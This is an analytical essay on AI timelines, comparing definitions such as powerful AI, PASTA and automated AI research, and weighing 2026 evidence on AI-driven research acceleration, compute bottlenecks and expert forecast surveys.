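|---|---|---|
| Smarter than Nobel winners in most fields | Mathematics, much of programming | Biology, and work that depends on judgment |
| All remote interfaces, with better skill than anyone | The interfaces exist | The best agent completed 16% of freelance projects in July |
| Tasks of hours, days or weeks | About a working week in software, at 50% success | Longer tasks, and knowing when to ask for clarification |
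| Control of physical tools | Not tested by the proofs | Running a biology laboratory |
| Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | The speed, for reading and writing | A million copies working on research |
| Independent or joint work | Teams of thousands in mathematics | Joint work without an automatic checker |

Amodei's framework explains why mathematics came first. A proof needs no animals, patients, particle accelerators or regulators, so intelligence is almost the only scarce input, and returns to it should be highest. The 2026 proofs support that part of his theory, but they are weak evidence about biology, where he expects the other factors to matter most.

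Read strictly, the definition requires an AI to have all six properties to be powerful AI, but in practice people treat it as a checklist. An unsigned notice of the January essay, *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, condensed the definition to five items. It judged that AI had the required speed in some areas, though not in learning as it works, and was making good progress with digital tools. It called intelligence across fields, long independent work and the coordination of many copies significant obstacles. The proofs have since made some of that assessment out of date, at least for mathematics.

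Amodei thinks the unevenness may not matter in the end, because models are improving fairly uniformly. But uniform improvement would not close the gaps between skills. If AI's time horizons for software and for visual computer use both kept doubling at METR's rate, the 40- to 100-fold gap between them would leave visual computer use 19 to 24 months behind software. That delay is long on a timeline of 5 to 10 years, though short for someone planning a career.

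Different combinations of the properties also have different effects. Solving open problems in mathematics took intelligence in one field, long tasks and teamwork, but not control of a laboratory. The cyberattacks needed even less. Compressing a century of biology would take nearly everything on the list. So Amodei's forecast of 5 to 10 years doesn't have a single starting point. In 2024 he counted from the arrival of powerful AI, whereas in September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the *next* 5 to 10 years. Either he believes that powerful AI has nearly arrived, or he has become more optimistic about what less powerful AI can do. A new laboratory technique as useful as CRISPR, proposed by AI and confirmed by experiment, would be much better evidence of what AI can do in biology than another famous theorem.

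## How much research must AI do before progress speeds up?

Amodei defines powerful AI by a list of abilities. Holden Karnofsky defines a similar endpoint, PASTA, only by its job, which is to do all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he says these activities include writing papers, brainstorming, designing experiments and working out how to manufacture things.

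PASTA could be a collection of AI systems. Karnofsky expects companies to build many different AIs, each with its own customers and revenue. One might write papers while another checks them for errors, a third judges whether their ideas are original, and "manager" AIs hand out the work. PASTA would exist once some set of these systems could do everything in research that used to require a person, even if nobody had planned it. The systems need not resemble people, since a program that finds errors in papers can be useless at everything else. Karnofsky introduced the term partly to avoid arguments about AGI, because he thinks something narrower would be enough to transform the world.

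Karnofsky argues that innovation can now grow only about as fast as the supply of human researchers, because computers help with research but can't do everything needed to have new ideas and make cheaper copies of themselves. PASTA could copy itself and run at higher speeds. If it were also as good as people at finding ways to make more and better PASTA, new ideas would lead to more researchers, who would have more ideas. He thinks this loop could cause explosive progress even if the AI never became better at research than people.

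Karnofsky's definition is demanding because "all" human activities would seem to include the work of laboratory technicians, whereas Amodei's geniuses may ask people to do that work. It is also vague, because Karnofsky doesn't say how much faster science has to go.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

AI research automation, in which AI does the work of the people who develop AI, is a narrower endpoint than PASTA. Nearly all of this work happens on computers, so it avoids the delays from working with cells and patients that limit progress in Amodei's forecast for biology. It also includes the most important part of Karnofsky's loop, AI that makes better AI. Many forecasters therefore expect AI research automation to come before PASTA and lead to it.

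The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, divides the route into milestones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines most of those below, and the test for an automated coder comes from a 2026 update by the group. "Research taste" means skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Test |
|---|---|---|
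| Automated coder | Replace the whole coding staff of an AI company | The leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do all AI research, which makes human researchers obsolete | Its research taste equals that of a staff in which everyone is as skilled as the best researcher |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far outdo the best human researcher | Its lead over the best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one |
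| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of American remote jobs |
| Artificial superintelligence | Far outdo the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks | Its lead over the best person is twice that person's lead over the median professional |

The test for an automated coder compares a staff of AIs with a staff of people. It doesn't require AI to be better than people at every coding task, so a company's AIs could pass it even if the company would still gain from employing engineers.

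A superhuman AI researcher must also be an automated coder, and the Project lets it use only 5% of the company's computing power for coding and 1% for choosing and interpreting experiments. These limits rule out an AI that matches the staff only by using up the computers they need for experiments.

"Twice the lead" is measured in standard deviations. If the best of 1,000 researchers is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, the superintelligent researcher would be 9.3 above it, a level that about one person in 100 billion billion would reach. No human could serve as a comparison, so this milestone is much harder to test than the first.

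The drop-in remote worker comes late in this sequence. The Project expects AI to take over AI research before it can do almost every other job at a computer.

### Speeding up part of a process

AI can take over most of a job without making the whole job much faster. Suppose AI does a share *p* of the work in a research project, *s* times as fast as people did, and people do the rest at their old speed. The project then goes faster by a factor of

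1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The work left to people limits how much AI can speed up a project, an effect computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can do 90 days of that work 100 times as fast. AI's part then takes 0.9 days, but people still need 10 days for theirs, so the project takes 10.9 days and is about 9 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would be only 10 times as fast.

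| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI is fast, the speedup depends almost entirely on how much work remains for people. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% multiplies the maximum speedup by ten, as does raising it from zero to 90%. AI can also create new work for people. If somebody has to spend five days checking the AI's work in the 100-day project, the speedup falls from 9.2 times to 6.3 times.

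The formula may underestimate the speedup, because it applies only if every step is necessary and none can overlap. A researcher can plan the next experiment while AI writes the code for this one. A team can also do more of the work that AI has sped up, for example by trying ten versions of an idea instead of arguing about which is best. Bazzichi and colleagues use a research function with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which allows for this kind of trade-off. If AI handles 90% of the tasks and its contribution grows a hundredfold, their function gives a 63-fold rise in research effort (100^0.9), compared with 9-fold under the formula.

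### When progress feeds on itself

Amdahl's law describes a project with a fixed amount of work. Research has no fixed amount, and each discovery changes how hard the next one is. Economists often describe it with an idea production function:

d*A*/d*t* = *θL*^*λ* *A*^*φ*

*A* is the stock of ideas, or in AI research the efficiency of the software, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast *A* grows. *L* is the amount of research labor and *θ* is a constant.

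The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much additional researchers help. It is usually below 1, because people duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. If *λ* is 0.5, ten times as much research labor produces ideas only about 3.2 times as fast (10^0.5), and producing them ten times as fast takes a hundred times as much labor. The AI Futures Project's model has a similar rule for coding, in which a hundred times as many coders get about as much done as the original coders working ten times as fast.

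The exponent *φ* (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if existing ideas mostly make new ones easier to find, and negative if they mostly make new ones harder to find because the easy discoveries are gone. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *θL*^*λ* *A*^(*φ* − 1). When *φ* is below 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls as ideas accumulate. Hiring ten times as many researchers speeds up growth only temporarily, so the number of researchers must keep rising to sustain the growth rate.

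AI might do that automatically. Suppose that software twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so that *L* grows in proportion to *A*. Then d*A*/d*t* is proportional to *A*^(*λ* + *φ*), and each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1 − *λ* − *φ*) times as long as the one before. With *λ* at 0.5, there are three cases:

- If *φ* = 0.3, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and the loop gradually loses force.
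- If *φ* = 0.5, every doubling takes equally long, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- If *φ* = 0.7, each doubling takes about 13% less time, and progress keeps accelerating until something outside the equation stops it.

With human researchers, growth would speed up by itself only if *φ* were above 1, but with AI researchers, *λ* + *φ* need only be above 1. So growth can speed up by itself even while ideas are getting harder to find.

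The AI Futures Project did a similar calculation for research taste in December 2025, assuming that AI had taken over all AI research and that only its research taste improved. In the median case, each doubling of the research speed-up took 20% longer than the one before, but in 38% of the simulations the doublings got shorter. The Project acknowledges that it had data for only some of the model's numbers and guessed the rest.

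### A list of what AI researchers do

Using either formula requires knowing how much of the work AI does. O\*NET, the government database that Epoch AI used to count remote tasks, is too coarse for this. Its closest occupation, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", has 15 tasks, and one of them, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", describes almost everything people do at an AI company.

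Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho therefore drew up a more detailed list, published in June as Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It has more than 60 tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running them, analyzing results and communicating. They split a task in two whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. They also went into more detail on tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree most about those.

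Epoch AI scores each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, AI helps, but a person directs most of the work and reviews everything. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls its scores quite subjective.

A list like this can show which parts of research a benchmark doesn't cover. It can't give *p* directly, because half of the tasks may take up only a tenth of researchers' time. Some tasks may also disappear without anyone automating them. Epoch AI gives the example of memos that summarize results, which AIs might not need if they can communicate in other ways. AI might also improve AI by methods so unlike today's that a list of human tasks would miss them.

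OpenAI has used the list to classify the text that its coding agents produce for researchers. Between January and August 2026, the amount of text grew in every category, notably in technical help and experiment monitoring. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total.

### Did OpenAI get its research intern?

In October 2025, Sam Altman set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. On September 6, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

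The announcement's best-known figure is that OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of an agent running, for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a mistaken approach counts as much as one that solves the problem.

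Success rates, which are more informative, generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. That is compatible with OpenAI's definition, since interns need supervision too. METR's estimate that the best models can do software tasks of about a working week also supports the "a few days" in the definition. So OpenAI probably met its goal as it defined it, but the definition is fairly easy to meet because it sets no minimum success rate and no limit on supervision. The company's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will be harder because people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

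### From code to productivity

The most detailed company figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. As of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity. The 80% also isn't *p* in Amdahl's law, because some of the code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error, a job the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they don't mean Anthropic is four years ahead, since without Claude it would have left most of the errors unfixed.

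AI does best at experiments with a fixed goal. When Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast the following April. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

In a more open-ended project, Anthropic asked Claude agents to work out how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which is a problem in AI safety. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

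There is less evidence about judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, a score above 50% doesn't mean Claude has better judgment than the researchers.

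In March, Anthropic surveyed 130 research employees about their overall productivity. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower, and outsiders were more skeptical. Redwood Research's April essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, on one straightforward reading, a fourfold gain would make AI as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It considers that very unlikely. METR (2026), in a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

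METR had reason to be cautious because one of its own studies found that AI sped up programmers by only 4% to 20%. METR thought this estimate was too low, however, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

This uncertainty greatly affects forecasts. The AI Futures Project now bases its forecasts mostly on coding "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, assumes that uplift is 2 today, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. This simple extrapolation gives an automated coder in about 21 months. Starting from the Anthropic staff's figure of 4 would give 13 months, and starting from METR's lowest figure of 1.04 would give almost four years.

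Time horizons would not be a safer basis for a forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one assumption in the Project's earlier model, whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

### Is AI itself improving faster?

Researchers can write eight times as much code without AI improving any faster. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, reports that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, but adds that it is hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress. In other sciences, a study that Bazzichi and colleagues cite found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics that scientists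 study has narrowed by almost 5%. More papers need not mean more discoveries, and the gap in output may arise because productive scientists are quicker to adopt AI.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR measured the pace of progress directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

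METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training isn't the explanation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra pace, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI multiplies its pace by about 1.7.

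Other reasonable ways to analyze the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the result to 1.4. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but the unreleased models make a lasting acceleration hard to deny. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

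Still, Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion. In its public risk report in August, the company estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version had a central estimate just below a factor of 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The result surprised some well-informed skeptics, including Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

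In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains step by step how staff can report such large gains if progress has only doubled. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. AI improves through better software and through more training compute. If growth in training compute hasn't sped up, software must improve two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double.
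2. Better software takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labor, so labor must be sped up by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, the speed-up in labor has to be larger still, perhaps tenfold, just to keep progress at its new pace.

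Cotra's tenfold estimate is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff now report informally. A company would need about a hundred times as many people to get a tenfold gain by hiring, according to the AI Futures Project's square-root rule for coding.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because it depends on the square root in the second step, an exponent of 0.5 that nobody has measured well. For software to improve 2.5 times as fast, labor has to speed up about sixfold if the exponent is 0.5, 21-fold if it is 0.3, and less than fourfold if it is 0.7. Still, the calculation shows that researchers can gain a lot while AI progress speeds up only modestly.

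### Does computing power cap the gain?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips as well as labor. On Cotra's assumption, enough additional labor can always make up for a shortage of chips, so a shortage slows progress but never stops it. Others think labor can't replace experiments so easily. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power were 0.5 and the two had equal weight, even unlimited AI labor could only double the pace of software progress on a fixed supply of chips.

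OpenAI's experience suggests that chips are scarce. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear. In August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work it analyzed fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. OpenAI's researchers have also each been running more experiments, but the company's supply of computing power grew over the same period, so AI may not explain all of the increase.

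Computing power also mattered in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Fully automated coding arrived about a year later when the group added experiments to its model. The group expects improvements in coding to matter less and less after that, because a company that can write any code instantly still has to wait for experiment results.

METR's assessment is the best evidence against a low cap. Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If software is already improving two to three times as fast, as Cotra estimates, it has reached or passed the cap that an elasticity of 0.5 would imply. But at the low end of METR's range, where overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, the cap could still hold. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

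Better researchers can also get more out of the same chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that an experiment chosen by a top researcher is worth about four times as much as one chosen by a median researcher. If AI chose experiments as well as the best person in the company, it could bring a large gain without new hardware. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at this, on tasks whose answers can be checked.

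AI can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, as it did when it sped up Anthropic's training code 52-fold. Eli Lifland, one of the Project's forecasters, adds that companies with abundant AI labor could switch to kinds of research that need fewer chips. But small experiments can mislead. The Claude agents' method for supervising stronger models worked well in their own tests but didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and a company can learn that only by running the full-scale experiment.

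So the evidence from 2026 counts against a limit close to the present pace. It is much weaker evidence on whether research could go ten or a hundred times as fast, because no company has come near that and any shortage of chips would get worse as research sped up. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, offer a rough estimate of how much chips matter. They propose capping the share of computing power that AI companies spend on making models more capable, which is 64% at the company in their example. They estimate that a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. So in their view, a company with less than a quarter of its research chips would still get there, but later.

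## Would the different endpoints be reached at the same time?

For years, forecasters had little reason to separate AGI, the drop-in remote worker and automated research, because many of them pictured AI ability as a single quantity that rises smoothly past the human level. If that were right, all three would arrive at about the same time, since a system as capable as a person could do whatever a person can.

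Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast used this picture. He placed GPT-2 at the level of a preschooler and GPT-4 at that of a smart high schooler, and expected similar progress to produce an AI researcher by 2027. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected to putting people and models on the same axis. Language models could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which a typical high schooler can't do, but one had also suggested thickening pizza sauce with glue. This objection has held up better than Kannegieter's other argument, that language models can't reason, which is hard to maintain after the mathematical proofs of 2026.

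Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives examples of jagged capability from spring 2026. Models knew more languages than any person and could finish coding tasks that take an expert several hours. But almost anyone could do better than the models at getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom, or at running a vending machine while somebody tried to scam them. An Epoch AI researcher asked ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser that an AI can operate, to move an article from Google Docs to two websites. It handled the footnotes badly, and the researcher estimated a 10% chance that AI could do the whole job by the end of 2026.

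This pattern means the endpoints are reached at different times, because most of them require AI to do every task in some set and so depend on the task it masters last. With jagged capability, the choice of set greatly affects the date. OpenAI's models reached one endpoint in September 2026, when they met the company's definition of a research intern. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, still missed another because it fell short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee.

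AI research is a remote job, so AI can't do *every* remote job before it can do AI research, though it could do most of them first. PASTA also includes laboratory work, so it could arrive after AI had taken over every job at a computer.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The best evidence that wording changes forecasts comes from a 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences, and 2,778 people, about 15%, took part. A random 1,714 of them answered a question about tasks, and 774 answered one about occupations.

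Grace and colleagues asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and in a separate question, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, they told respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". They then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

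An occupation consists of tasks, and coordinating those tasks is arguably one more task. If machines beat surgeons at every task in surgery, it is hard to see what would keep them from doing a surgeon's job. The forecast date for all tasks should therefore be about the same as the date for all occupations, or later, but it was 69 years earlier. Respondents were randomly assigned one question or the other, so differences between the two groups can't easily explain the gap. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey, in which researchers put the full automation of labor 122 years away.

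*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the gap also appears in the raw answers, so the curve fitting did not create it either. People asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. People asked for the chance at a fixed date 20 years away gave a median of 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. The 2116 figure is uncertain, however, because the fixed dates went no further than 50 years ahead and the rest of those curves is extrapolation. For 2080 and 2100, opinion about occupations split into one large group near zero and another near certainty, so the average describes neither group.

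Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but one of several explanations they suggest is that respondents thought of tasks as mental and of occupations as including physical work. But the survey also asked respondents to the occupations question to name a job that would be among the last for machines to take over, and they most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77). If they had seen physical work as the main obstacle, one would expect more of them to have named jobs such as plumber or electrician.

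Respondents may also have given the date when machines would actually replace workers, despite the instruction not to. This mistake is easy to make, and Sarma and colleagues made it.

A less likely explanation is that only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This would explain the gap only if many researchers expected a disaster to set AI back by decades and had it in mind when they answered.

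The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Respondents had to estimate when four particular occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, and think of an especially difficult one, before they estimated a date for all occupations. Someone who has just been thinking about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has been asked about "every task" in the abstract. This could happen even if everyone read the question correctly, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

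The form of the answer made a large difference even for the tasks question alone. People who gave a year for a fixed probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a fixed year put it 34 years away.

A claim such as "AI researchers expect AGI by 2047" depends heavily on which result the writer picked. Adamczewski found that people had reported the tasks date far more widely than the occupations date. He got 2073 when he combined the two questions and used medians instead of averages. He recommends quoting a range rather than a single year, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

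These dates are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and it took three. They expected AI to wire a new house ten years before it solved such a problem, which suggests that they misjudged the order of events as well as the dates. They even expected AI to be able to do every task before 2050, but different people answered the two questions, so this doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives an earlier example. In 2022 researchers expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

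### What newer panels expect

AI Impacts, which runs the survey, did a fourth round in 2024, but its *FAQ* described the results as still to come. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports more recent forecasts, made in April and May 2026 by a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

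The Institute's strict definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. For the experts, an 80% chance of the event and a 50% chance that, if it happens, it comes by 2050 give only a 40% chance by that year, though news reports are likely to quote 2050 alone.

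The same experts also rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average they gave a 24% chance that AI would rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans, for a combined 35% chance of something close to Karnofsky's transformative AI. Their forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because the two questions differ in form, but it suggests that many experts think AI could transform the world before it can do nearly every office job.

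Other groups expect much earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median date for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task is 2030. Epoch AI describes the forecasters as roughly "junior AI professionals", many of whom thought that such AI might have terrible consequences. They chose to take part, so they don't represent the whole field. But their forecasts of AI's benchmark scores in 2025 were about right, a record that most groups lack. Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* in November 2026 that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

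The expert panel's record gives some reason to move its dates earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so soon after the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, though AI experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. However, accurate short-term forecasts don't guarantee accurate longer ones, and benchmark scores can rise quickly while AI remains unable to do a whole occupation.

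### Will AI research come first?

Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project expect AI to take over AI research before most other jobs. The automated researchers would then solve whatever problems remained. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disagree in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They think AI will first spread through ordinary jobs across the economy, and that this broad automation will always matter more to growth than automated research.

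They note that American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and estimate that private and public research and development (R&D) together contributed about 0.4 percentage points of that, or roughly 20%. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labor in general as on labor for R&D. So they argue that if AI can do people's work, the biggest gain should come from the work employers spend the most on.

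The 20% figure probably understates the role of R&D, because companies buy more equipment partly when new inventions make it worth buying. In the standard model of long-run growth, 0.4 points of productivity growth eventually raise output per worker by about 0.7 points (0.4 divided by 0.6, labor's share of output). That would be about 35% of the growth, still less than half. Output figures also leave out much of what people want from research, such as a cure for cancer.

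The large total value of broad automation also doesn't mean it will come first. By Erdil and Barnett's figures, 1% more labor raises output by about 0.6%, and 1% more R&D raises it by about 0.12%. Suppose the first AI workers added the equivalent of 5% of the country's labor. Spread across all jobs, they would raise output by about 3%. Put into research, they would double the number of researchers, and if laboratories doubled too, output would rise by about 9% over a period of years. Without the extra laboratories, the gain would be smaller. While AI workers are scarce, research may be the best place to use them. Broad automation adds more only once there are enough of them to do a large share of all work.

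Erdil and Barnett also doubt that automated AI research would lead to runaway progress, because experiments need chips. They cite a study of American manufacturing that put the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital at 0.7. If the same value held for researchers and chips, and the two had equal weight, unlimited AI researchers would make software progress only about five times as fast. They add that scientists have automated parts of research for decades, including much of the programming, and progress has not accelerated dramatically.

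That last point is now out of date for AI itself, since METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026. But a twofold speed-up is below the fivefold limit, so it doesn't refute the argument about chips. AI could also help design better chips. Erdil and Barnett reply that making those chips in quantity would require AI throughout the semiconductor industry and probably beyond it, which would already be broad automation.

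Their third argument is that research requires too many different abilities for AI to master it early. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do require abstract reasoning alone, and only one of those six is among the five most important. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. By the time AI could do all of that, they argue, it would already have taken over many jobs that are more routine.

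This is a good argument about PASTA but a weaker one about AI research, which involves no tissue samples. AI research is also an attractive early target for automation. Researchers' salaries are high, so even an expensive AI could pay for itself. Mistakes often waste only computing time, and one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, which isn't true of surgery. Few laws require a person to do the work. AI companies know the job well and have years of their own code and experiments to train models on.

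However, AI research still involves more long projects, coordination and judgment about what to try next than many accounting and customer service jobs. Erdil and Barnett expect these abilities to arrive late, and planning was still a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents did for researchers in 2026. Which jobs are automated first therefore depends on whether AI companies' efforts to automate their own work can make up for its difficulty. Todd estimates about a 25% chance of AI that can automate AI research before 2029.

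### What would a forecaster see first?

The two orders lead to different expectations about the years before AI takes over AI research:

| What to watch | If AI research comes first | If broad automation comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress | Rises sharply as AI does more of the research | Depends mainly on spending on chips |
| AI companies' computing power | More of it goes to their own research | More of it serves paying customers |
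| Jobs outside AI | Most change little until later | Many disappear in visible waves |
| Large economic effects | Follow automated research | Begin before automated research |

If AI research is automated first, the early signs will mostly be inside a few companies, in unreleased models and private data, so steady employment figures would be little help in judging how close automated research is. If broad automation comes first, steady employment would be evidence that automated research is not yet close. Erdil and Barnett expect several waves of job losses before AI causes explosive growth, which would give governments and voters more warning.

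Sarma and colleagues propose two signs that should make planners reconsider the assumption that AGI is far away: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI doing more than half of AI research. Both signs would be timely if AI research were automated first. If broad automation came first, planners who watched only for these signs might miss years of disruption in other jobs. Todd suggests that people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development, and instead expect revenue and computing power to drive progress, should watch for the drop-in remote worker.

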